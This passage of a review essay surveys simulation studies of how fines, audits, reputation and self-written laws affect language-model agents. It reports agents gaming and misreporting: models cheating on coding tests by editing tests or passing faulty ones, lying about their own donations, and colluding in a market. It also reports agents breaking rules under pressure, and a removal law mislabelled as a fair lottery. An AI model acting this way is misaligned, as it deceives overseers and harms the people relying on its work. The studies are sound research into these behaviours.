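If these words mean chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, as the researchers assumed, the fines cost $480, $2,400 and $5,760 on average. An agent that cared only about the company's money would break the rule under the small fine and obey it under the large one.

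When the rule was a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs. Adding the small fine made several models less compliant. The table shows how often each of six models chose a certified vendor, as a percentage of runs.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine | Neutral statement, small fine |
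|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so Llama's drop from 100% to 96% could easily be chance, but Gemini's drop from 100% to 34% is too large for that. Gemini returned to 100% under the large fine. Two models outside the table, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied at least 84% of the time under both wordings, whatever the fine.

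Okamoto and colleagues compare this result to the effect of the fine at the Haifa daycare centers and argue that naming a penalty turns a prohibition into a price. However, agents that were told about the fine were also told that an audit was unlikely. An agent that had assumed serious consequences for breaking state law would have learned that the company would probably get away with it. This explanation is consistent with ordinary deterrence, and is supported by the return to full compliance under the large fine. A test with a small but certain fine would help distinguish the two explanations.

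### Fines against orders from inside the company

Other signals from within the company often outweighed the fine. In tests with the neutral wording, adding a manager's permission to choose any vendor reduced compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of minimizing costs reduced five models' compliance to between 0% and 4% at every level of fine. With the large fine, choosing the cheapest uncertified vendor to save money would probably have cost the company more, because that vendor costs $8,560 on average, including the fine, compared with $5,200 for the certified one.

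A deadline had an even larger effect. When the employee said the order was urgent, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less under the neutral wording and the small fine. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked returned only Qwen to 100%. The certified vendors took at least a week to deliver, so some agents may have treated obeying the law and meeting the employee's deadline as incompatible.

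Evidence that the state enforced the rule greatly increased compliance. With the small fine, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, statistically significant in only two models.

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that deterrence theory partly describes the behavior of Gemini and Grok, while legitimacy theory, which holds that people obey rules when they accept the authority behind them, describes that of GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama. They also conclude that expressive theories, which treat law as a signal of what is acceptable, help explain the response to news about other companies.

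Legitimacy probably explains the results best overall, provided that it includes the authority of managers and boards. With the same large fine, Gemini complied every time when the rule was a command and 18% of the time when the prompt called it optional. Agents that didn't comply had usually noticed the rule, since 96% of the 6,743 noncompliant answers the researchers classified mentioned it.

The averages for each model, which range from 43.5% to 89.5%, exaggerate lawbreaking because they include the runs in which the prompt said that certification was optional. Also, the company pays the fine, and Penny has no money to lose. The experiment therefore shows how an agent weighs its employer's risks against its instructions, but not whether it would obey to avoid a sanction on itself.

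### Agents cast as citizens, workers and a company

In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agents play people who face punishment themselves. The researchers created 10,000 characters, with ages, incomes, education and other traits drawn from national statistics, and had a language model choose what each would do. One scenario offered a chance to shoplift from a luxury store, another to attack someone with a bottle in a bar, and a third to take part in the sex trade. Each scenario had two legal options and one that was illegal in at least some of the countries.

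The prompts described six levels of punishment risk. At the lowest, where people rarely got into trouble, simulated crime rose well above its rate in prompts that didn't mention punishment. It declined as the threat grew and reached zero in all three scenarios at the fourth level, where serious consequences were likely. These results are for Qwen2.5-72B playing residents of one developed country, and the patterns were similar for other countries.

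Crime fell as the threat of punishment rose, which fits Becker's model, but it disappeared completely, whereas in human populations some people offend despite a serious threat. Each higher threat level described punishment as both more likely and harsher, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Wang and colleagues point out that the models' crime rates often resembled official ones when prompts didn't mention punishment. Qwen's assault rate in one developed country was 0.25%, against a recorded 0.26%. But Llama 3.3's was 12%, and recorded crime rates don't measure how likely a person is to offend when given the opportunity. The close matches may reflect crime statistics the models have learned.

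It is unclear whether a model that plays a citizen shows how it would act as itself. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700, and almost all of those answers came from the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

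Models clearly answer differently when they play a human, but their answers as themselves don't reliably predict their conduct either. GPT-5.6 Sol chose no shortcuts in 200 dilemmas and then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. The simulated citizens are therefore mainly evidence of what models expect people to do. They are better evidence of how agents behave when operators give them a similar role and goal, such as maximizing a company's profit.

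*Law in Silico* includes such an agent in a second simulation, run on a DeepSeek model. A company tried to maximize its profit while three workers tried to protect their pay, hours and safety over four simulated months. Some runs had no laws. Others started without laws, but a language model could write them in response to the workers' lawsuits, and language models judged the cases and set the penalties.

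Without law, the workers protested and went on strike. In six runs, the company tried eight times to divide them, for instance by offering one worker better pay. Seven attempts left fewer than two workers protesting. The workers' welfare averaged 58.8 on the researchers' scale without law and 67.5 with laws that developed over time. The company looked for another loophole when the law closed one.

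In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favored the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favor. The company exploited the workers more aggressively from the start, and eventually made them work longer and spent less on their safety. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 when the courts were honest. The company could also use the corrupt courts against the workers, and its own lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3.

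High litigation costs left the courts honest but made them harder to use. In runs that began with basic labor laws, average welfare was 74.7 when suing was free and 69.6 when workers had to pay a fee and miss work to sue. Workers who had to pay also spent more of their turns on their normal jobs, which suggests that the fee and missed work discouraged them from resisting, a mild case of an institution failing because people don't use it.

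The researchers ran each version only six times. If the published spreads describe differences between runs, a rough calculation suggests that both welfare gaps could easily be due to chance, while the rise in the company's lawsuits is unlikely to be. The researchers chose which runs had corrupt courts, so worker unrest or company misconduct can't have caused the corruption. But those courts were corrupt from the start, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when honest courts become corrupt.

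### Officers in a traffic town

Yehia and colleagues tested the effect of a physically present authority on pedestrian agents that sometimes had a good reason to break a traffic rule. Before acting, each PAVE agent checks whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is a lawful alternative. It then uses these checks to score the violation's legitimacy from 1 to 100. The agent's instructions tell it to comply if the score is below a threshold based on its personality.

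In the main scenario, eight agents must escape a café fire through an intersection with a red light. With GPT-4o as the model, they broke no traffic rules before the fire but broke them at 81% of opportunities during it. They began obeying the rules again about four time steps after leaving the area affected by the fire. The next morning, agents who used the intersection broke the rules at rates of 3% to 8%, depending on the model.

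The researchers then repeated the fire scenario with scripted officers at two intersections telling the agents to hold back. The agents obeyed 94% of the time, even when they judged a violation legitimate. They took 5% of opportunities to commit a violation when within three map squares of an officer, and 65% when more than twelve squares away.

These results reflect the simulation's design rather than how agents behave spontaneously. Even the effect of distance is partly built in, because the instructions tell each agent to treat detection as less likely when an officer is farther away. In addition, the café exit had no officer, so agents far from the officers were probably closer to the fire and had more reason to run.

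Simpler agents without the PAVE design provide better evidence of spontaneous conduct. They obeyed the officers during the fire only 16% of the time. In a separate test, agents late for a meeting watched someone else cross against the light. The simpler agents followed 58% of the time on the first day, when there was no officer, and 42% of the time on the second, when an officer stood nearby and said nothing. The officer may have deterred some of them, but the officer always appeared on the second day, so the order of the days could also explain the change.

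The return to normal after the fire is weak evidence about the effect of losing authority, because the fire and the officers' orders ended together and the agents no longer had a reason to break the rules. A test of deterrence would remove the officers while the agents still had something to gain by crossing.

### Two studies that found no clear deterrent

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether software that blocks forbidden actions also discourages agents from attempting them. They gave six models access to simulated databases and other tools in fields such as finance and medicine. Users asked for sensitive data, often with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In some runs, nothing checked the agent's actions. In others, software silently recorded violations, and in the rest, it blocked them and told the agent.

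Blocking had no detectable effect on how often agents attempted something forbidden. For each model, the share of runs with no forbidden attempt differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between unmonitored runs and runs with blocking.

This null result doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 252 runs per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 to 13 points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 5 points. Both chances were probably lower in practice, because three runs of each setup repeated the same scenario.

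Even with a larger sample, the study would not have tested a threat that agents know about, because the agents had no warning that the software was active and found out only when it blocked them. By then, the study had already counted the run as a violation, so learning about the software could hardly improve the result. The blocked agents also faced no penalty beyond the refusal. The study therefore shows that a hidden barrier doesn't deter, as Becker's model would predict.

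The barrier still reduced the share of runs in which private data appeared in an agent's answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. A prompt telling agents to check that an action was authorized had a larger effect on attempts, raising the share of runs without an attempt by 15 to 42 percentage points.

Ozer and Nti did announce their enforcement in advance. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent cheated if it edited the tests, which the instructions prohibited, or made its program pass the faulty test. In half of the 600 runs, they included a note that a human auditor would review every file change.

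The note reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but plausible effects ranged from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. The effect was not statistically significant, even before the researchers corrected for testing four hypotheses.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 runs, so the note couldn't improve their behavior. In the other 360 runs, cheating fell from 77% without the note to 69% with it. By a rough calculation that ignores the study's adjustments for model and task, 360 runs give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 13 points. A drop as small as the one observed would usually go undetected, so the result is better described as uncertain than as evidence that audits don't work.

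The note's effect also varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% with the note, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed. Ozer and Nti later added Kimi K3, which cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it. These comparisons were exploratory, but Kimi K3's drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The models' statements about punishment did not predict which of them responded to an auditor. In the earlier dilemmas, DeepSeek and Qwen often cited fear of getting caught as their reason for refusing a shortcut, and GPT-5.6 never did. A town operator who interviewed these agents would probably have misjudged which ones an auditor would influence.

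A clearer instruction reduced cheating more than the auditor did. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and told agents to leave such a test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in the 280 runs that followed. The new text also said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, so agents had both a clearer rule and an honest way to finish the task. Much of the original cheating may have come from conflicting instructions, which punishment alone would not resolve.

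### The same market with a written rule and with penalties

In all of these tests, agents read about enforcement or met it briefly. In a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead ran a market in which agents experienced penalties round after round. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. They can't communicate, but they can collude if each leaves one product to the other and charges a monopoly price for the one it keeps.

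The experiment was based on an earlier one in which a unit cost either 40 or 50 to make, and a product's price was 100 minus half its total output. If the firms competed, each would earn about 1,444 a round and customers would pay about 63 a unit. If they colluded by splitting the market, each would earn 1,800, about 356 more, and customers would pay 70.

One set of runs had no rule against this, and another had a written ban in the prompt. In a third, software checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. In the example, even the lowest fine would be 630 (35% of 1,800), enough to make collusion unprofitable if a firm expected to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. A firm could reduce its penalties by competing again.

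The researchers ran 90 markets under each condition, using three models separately and in pairs. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms divided each market beyond the competitive level.

| | No rule | Written rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
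| Gemini 2.5 Flash against itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written rule made little difference overall and may have made GPT-5 Mini's behavior worse. With penalties, collusion was lower than in either of the other conditions for every model and every pair. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that enforcement can change what language-model agents do.

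This result doesn't prove that the fines alone were responsible. In the runs with penalties, a notice each round replaced the written ban in the prompt. It described each firm's standing, the penalties and how to recover. The notices may have helped by making clear which conduct counted as collusion. Penny could easily see which vendors had certificates, but collusion is harder to identify, because a firm that concentrates on its cheaper product may simply be running its business well. Runs with the same notices and no fines would separate the two effects. The software also penalized some of the same patterns that the researchers used to rate collusion, so the ratings may overstate how competitive the markets became.

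The threat alone was not enough to make the firms comply. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 markets. In those markets, the first sanction came in about the fifth round, even though the agents had already read about the penalties. Teo's small models hardly adjusted to what had happened in earlier rounds, but these agents kept notes and saw up to 30 rounds of market history, so they could learn from a fine. Still, the number of sanctions suggests that they had not internalized the rule. They would probably begin to collude again if the software were switched off, but the experiment did not test this.

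## Reputation and gossip among language-model agents

After the body that imposes fines closes, agents can still remember who cheated, warn each other, and refuse to trade with cheaters. Reputation could therefore restrain agents after formal enforcement ends. Researchers have tested whether reputation restrains language-model agents, though in groups that had no other enforcement to begin with.

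### When a good record is worth its cost

Two agents that trade every day can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Agents that meet only once can instead help those who have helped others, which is called indirect reciprocity. Researchers study it with the donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favor.

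Suppose donors give unless they know that the recipient has refused to give in the past, and they know a recipient's record with probability q. Each agent is a donor as often as a recipient. An agent that always gives earns b − c from one turn in each role. An agent that never gives pays nothing and receives b only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b on average. Giving pays better when

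b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, first showed that cooperation can evolve through indirect reciprocity only if the chance of knowing a recipient's record exceeds the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit. The same condition also applies to an agent deciding whether to help.

If giving costs 1 coin and is worth 3 to the recipient, cooperation holds only when the share of records that donors know, q, exceeds one third. When donors know half of all records, an agent that refuses to give saves 1 coin but loses 1.5 on average. When they know only a quarter, it loses 0.75, so refusing pays and cooperation fails. If agents value the next round's coins at a fraction δ of today's, cooperation requires δq to exceed one third.

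Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. If nobody gives to anyone, an agent gains nothing from a good record, so universal refusal is also stable, no matter how complete the records are.

Agents also need a shared rule for judging conduct, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls an assessment rule. The simplest rule counts every refusal to help as bad, even when the recipient is a known cheat, so donors who punish cheats damage their own records. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, note that this rule is unstable in evolutionary models, while rules that also consider the recipient's record can last.

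### Gossip between agents that never meet twice

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, which puts the threshold at one fifth. Nine agents played 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once, so each agent had four chances to give. The researchers prompted the agents to care only about their own long-run payoff.

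Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and in runs without gossip nobody else ever learned of it. In runs with gossip, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a short message about the donor, and the message stayed in a public log. Before deciding, a donor read the log, its own memories and a warning in the prompt that the recipient's message might affect how others treated the donor later.

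Some prompts described the game as continuing indefinitely and others as ending after exactly 36 rounds, but all games stopped at 36. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors gave.

| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
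| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip clearly caused the increase, since the researchers decided which groups had it. But each group had gossip either throughout or not at all, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do when they lose a working log. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are also uncertain, because results varied widely across the five runs.

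When agents knew which round was last, six of the eight stopped giving almost entirely. A good record is worthless after the final round, so cooperation unravels as it does between fixed partners. The games were equally long whether or not agents knew the last round, so only their beliefs about the future can explain the difference. Giving by these six depended on what they could gain later, which is almost the opposite of internalized compliance. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time, even when it had nothing to gain.

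Changing δ, which is how much agents were told to value the future, had a similar effect. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never gave when δ was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, but it gave in 80% of rounds when δ was 0.5 and in all of them when δ was 0.99. GPT-4o Mini gave in at least 99% of rounds at all three values.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reasoning models such as o1-mini were the worst free-riders. Zhu and colleagues argue that such models follow incentives more closely and aren't inherently less cooperative. Their best evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated 100% of the time in reasoning mode and 68% in chat mode in a second game, where both partners chose at the same time and then gossiped about each other. If this pattern holds for today's much stronger models, they should cooperate more reliably while their records matter and more reliably stop cooperating when those records don't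 matter.

Reviews had a similar effect in a simulated market where sellers could save money by making poor products. Sellers run by DeepSeek in reasoning mode chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. Sellers run by o4-mini chose high quality more than 80% of the time even without reviews, and adding reviews barely changed that rate.

The wording of gossip also affected giving. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's giving fell from 98% to 20%. Telling everyone that 1 meant approval raised it to 99%. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed a public body to tell them what counted as a wrong, but ordinary language may already give agents much of that common standard.

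### Altruists and programmed learners

An earlier system, RepuNet, started from conditions more favorable to reputation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 20 agents running GPT-4o Mini, half described as altruistic and half as self-interested. After each meeting, an agent updated a written opinion of its partner and a score from −1 to 1, then decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip to an agent of its choice, which rated the gossip's credibility.

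The next table shows the cooperation percentage over the last five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program and an investment game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation only | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip only | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Gossip added little here, probably because agents could meet again and judge partners from experience. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, donors had never met their recipients, so gossip was their only source of information.

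The bottom row also shows that the altruistic descriptions achieved little on their own. Even if every cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma came from an altruist, altruists cooperated less than a fifth of the time. Part of the improvement with reputation may come from isolating selfish agents rather than changing their behavior, since agents cut ties with partners they rated poorly. If so, the selfish agents could exploit others again once the ratings disappeared and contact resumed.

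Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied how far gossip should travel when agents' contacts keep changing. The agents were not language models but reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They averaged their opinions of others with those of their neighbors, and each agent's own reputation counted directly toward its reward. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, cooperation rose from almost nothing to about 95% of rounds, regardless of how far gossip traveled. The groups changed constantly, so agents soon observed most of the others directly.

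How widely gossip spread mattered more in a game where ten agents picked apples that stopped growing back if a patch was stripped bare. Reputation more than doubled the harvest, and the apples lasted longest when every agent heard every opinion. But this also made earnings less equal. Wu suggests that everyone targeted agents with bad reputations, leaving them little chance to recover.

Because reputation was part of the reward, the experiment doesn't show that agents would have discovered its value themselves. Lin and colleagues found that standard learning methods often fail to discover it, since the benefit of a good deed arrives late and through other agents' opinions. Their own method explicitly traces how a good deed affects those opinions and, through them, later payoffs. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Language models can work out the same link from a description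 of the game, as DeepSeek's written justifications show.

### When records vanish

A log can lose messages, and agents with limited memory may never read some of the messages it keeps. Zhu and colleagues put the entire public history into each prompt, which they acknowledge would not work in a large population. They suggest retrieving only messages about the current partner. If retrieval fails often enough, q falls below c/b.

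Losing old records is less dangerous than losing the ability to make new ones, because a donor's incentive to give depends on whether future partners will learn what it does today. Wiping the log once gives past cheats a fresh start, but if the log keeps recording, a later refusal will still hurt the donor's reputation. Once the log stops recording, new refusals no longer have that effect, even if every old message remains readable.

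Missing records also make it harder to judge conduct. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) built a mathematical model in which both donors and observers may not know an agent's reputation. An observer who sees a donor refuse to help an agent whose reputation the observer doesn't know can't tell whether the donor was selfish or was punishing a cheat.

Studies of language-model agents have compared groups with and without reputation, but they did not delete records partway through or vary the share of records that donors could see. Hiding a random share of messages in Zhu and colleagues' game would test the threshold directly. Cooperation should start to fail when donors can see only about one record in five, unless agents refuse to help anyone whose record is missing.

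### When records are false

False records hurt honest agents and protect cheats. If a share e of the known records is wrong, donors refuse an honest agent with probability qe and a cheat with probability q(1 − e). The condition for cooperation becomes

q(1 − 2e) > c/b.

When a donor gives up 1 unit of payoff to give the recipient 3, and donors know all of the records, cooperation survives until a third of the records are wrong. If donors know only half of the records, cooperation fails once one in six is wrong.

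In Zhu and colleagues' theoretical model, what recipients report doesn't affect their own payoff, so they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Even a small gain from lying could therefore corrupt the records. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents did stand to gain from lying, and some of them falsely reported competitors.

Language models also produced false gossip without any obvious motive. One Qwen agent condemned a donor for refusing to give, although the donor had given, and urged others not to help that donor. A Gemini agent praised a donor that had refused.

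Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lying by adding two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and invented complaints about the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two liars. The regular agents compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the liars.

Letting donors publish their own accounts did more damage. Llama's giving fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi's from 73% to 22% and Qwen's from 69% to zero, and all three often claimed to have given when they hadn't. One Qwen agent expected the recipient to contradict its lie but reasoned that later donors would not know whom to believe. DeepSeek in reasoning mode gave every time and never lied, and o4-mini gave 94% of the time. Gossip clearly failed to sustain giving in Llama, Kimi and Qwen, three of the eight models, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that it remains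 robust when donors can lie.

### When agents change identity

An agent can also escape its record by changing its name. If it can do so at will and donors trust newcomers completely, even perfect records don't deter it from refusing to give, because it can still receive help under the new name.

Donors can protect themselves by refusing newcomers with some probability p. An agent that refuses to give and then changes its name saves c but loses pb on average, so this stops being profitable once p exceeds c/b. In the example, donors must turn away at least a third of newcomers. Honest newcomers are refused too, and each refused gift costs the group 2 coins. Charging more than 1 coin for a new name would deter cheats without these refusals, but someone would have to issue names and collect the fee.

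Zhu, Ren and Wu and their colleagues all kept identities fixed, so their results don't show whether language models would change identity to escape a bad reputation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't show this either, because it gave every agent a new identity number each round, whether or not the agent had free-ridden. Such escapes may be a bigger problem with software than with people, because an operator can restart an agent under a new name in seconds. Attaching records to the operator or the underlying model would make escape harder, but honest agents would then share the blame for the conduct of other agents with the same operator or model.

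### What reputation can replace

After a tribunal closes, reputation can still deter some of the misbehavior the tribunal deterred if agents need each other's help, expect to stay and can learn how others behaved. It works best against small, repeated temptations. In the example, an agent that expects to give and receive ten more times would earn 20 coins by staying in good standing. The prospect of losing that income would deter it from stealing 5 coins, but not from stealing 25, even if everyone heard about the theft. A tribunal could set a larger fine or order the thief to return the money.

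A tribunal can also fine an agent in the last round, when reputation no longer deters, and it can punish an agent that needs nothing from the others. When a donor and a recipient give conflicting accounts, a tribunal can examine the evidence and settle the dispute for everyone. With gossip alone, each agent has to decide whom to believe, and an agent with an undeserved bad reputation cannot appeal.

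Reputation may also fail when the tribunal does. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment relied on a permanent log that the researchers maintained and everyone could read. If a town's only record of conduct is the tribunal's case file, closing the tribunal could remove both the threat of a fine and the information agents need to avoid thieves.

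## Simulated governments: voting, self-made law and corrupt authority

Agents that lose their tribunal could try to build a new one. They would have to propose rules, agree on them and give someone the power to apply them, who might then abuse it. Researchers have simulated these steps with language-model agents, so far in groups that keep the same form of government throughout. The results show how agents fare under good, bad or missing institutions, but not what they do after a working one collapses.

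### A fishery where agents write the law

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, introduced GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery in which agents write laws as computer code. As in GovSim, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and the fish they leave double. If S is the stock before fishing, H the total catch and C the most fish the lake can hold in the next round, the next round's stock is

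min(C, 2 × max(0, S − H)).

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

Each round, the agents choose their catches and then discuss the result. Any agent can propose a law, written as a short Python program that changes catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury or the group's membership. The simulator tests the program on a copy of the game and shows voters a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

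Rehm ran 40 games under each condition, five with each of eight models. In the table, a run succeeds if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. A round counts as overfished if the total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity.

| | Abundance | Tight supply | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake's final capacity | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch at that capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Catch that five agents need | 35 | 35 | 35 |
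| Successful runs without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Successful runs with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Rounds overfished without laws | 20.8% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rounds overfished with laws | 19.8% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

Under abundance, 30 of the 40 communities with laws succeeded, compared with 21 of the 40 without. Rehm matched the runs in pairs. In 12 pairs only the community with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the community without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six comparisons, and correcting for that raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in four of five runs, up from none, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three successes to one.

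Overfishing barely changed, so greater restraint can't explain most of the gain. With Qwen 3.5 122B, the success rate under abundance rose from 60% to 100% even though the share of overfished rounds also rose, from 7% to 35%. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 never overfished, yet at least one agent starved in every run because some agents caught too little to live on. A law can prevent this by moving fish from agents with a surplus to those in need.

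Survival is therefore a poor measure of whether agents follow rules. In this game, software applied the laws and by default took back any catch above the limit, so agents gained little by exceeding it. A run could also count as a success after the agents had voted members out. In one game under fatal scarcity, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted 3 to 2 for a law that removed four of the five, including the agent that wrote it. The last agent reached round 12 without starving, so the run counted as a success. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code selected agents for removal based on how long they had been in the game.

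### Why agents rejected laws that might have saved them

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can yield 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents, so removing one agent early could have saved the other four. Across all three levels of scarcity, 16.9% of the agents' proposals would have immediately removed an agent named on the ballot. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits and 23.4% of proposed welfare laws.

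Self-interest explains part of this. Agents nearly always wrote removal laws in general terms, and learned whom a law would remove only when the simulator tested it. In games under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time when the test showed that only others would be removed, and 19% when it showed that they would be removed themselves. But even agents that a law would have spared rarely supported it. Many of the laws were also harsh. Of the 118 under fatal scarcity that would have removed anyone, 91 would have removed at least two agents.

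To see how the ballot affected the vote, Rehm had models vote on edited versions of a law that agents had passed. One version removed an agent immediately and named it on the ballot. The other removed the same agent only if the stock fell to 10 or below, and its ballot named nobody. Models approved the immediate version in 8.3% of votes and the deferred version in 54.7%. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

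A follow-up tested the timing of a removal separately from whether the ballot named the agent to be removed. Timing mattered more, since an immediate removal won only 15.0% of votes even when the ballot withheld the name. Naming the agent reduced support for a deferred removal by 38.6 percentage points when that agent was the voter, but by only 5.5 points when it was someone else.

Rehm concludes that how a choice is presented to agents matters more than their ethical beliefs. However, deferring a removal also changes the policy itself. A law that removes someone only in an emergency may never remove anyone, and voters could reasonably prefer it for that reason. Agents enacted 66 such laws during the games, but only 24 were in runs where a member was later removed.

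If a community waits, the lake may be beyond saving by the time the law takes effect. Communities that first removed someone in the first three rounds succeeded in all seven runs, while those that waited until at least round seven succeeded in only one of six. These are few runs, and the communities that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

A single note added to the prompt could also reverse how agents voted. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and one telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also promised a reward for sacrifice, so it did more than appeal to duty. Still, changes this large make it hard to conclude that these models have a stable willingness to sacrifice themselves.

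Procedural rules also affected how agents voted. A note allowing removal only after a documented violation and a warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling voters that the agent would not survive reduced it by only 10. If the agents in a town respond the same way, they may be reluctant to punish thieves after the tribunal closes, because nobody can hold a proper hearing.

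### A reserve, more reasoning and a dictator

Rehm also tested three variants of the game under fatal scarcity. Some communities began with 100 units in the treasury, some used extended reasoning, and some had a dictator who could enact laws without a vote. The next table compares them with ordinary majority rule. The average number of survivors counts a run that ended early as zero survivors.

| | Successful runs | Average survivors at round 12 | Rounds overfished | Laws enacted per run |
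|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 2.5% | 0.45 | 57.7% | 3.7 |
| With a reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 | 57.3% | 5.0 |
| With extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 35.0% | 10.6 |
| With a dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 48.6% | 3.3 |

The reserve made removing members unnecessary. At its final capacity, the lake falls 7 units a round short of feeding five agents, so the 100-unit reserve could cover the gap for 14 rounds, though the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. Ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five members, and proposals to remove a member fell from 23% of all proposals to 6%. Overfishing stayed the same, which again shows that a community can survive without fishing more carefully.

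Extended reasoning produced the same number of successes, but all eleven came from reducing the membership. Agents passed 62% of proposals, compared with 24% under ordinary majority rule, and they overfished less often. Reasoning helped these communities survive, though often at the expense of some members, whereas in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reasoning models such as o1-mini undermined the group by free-riding.

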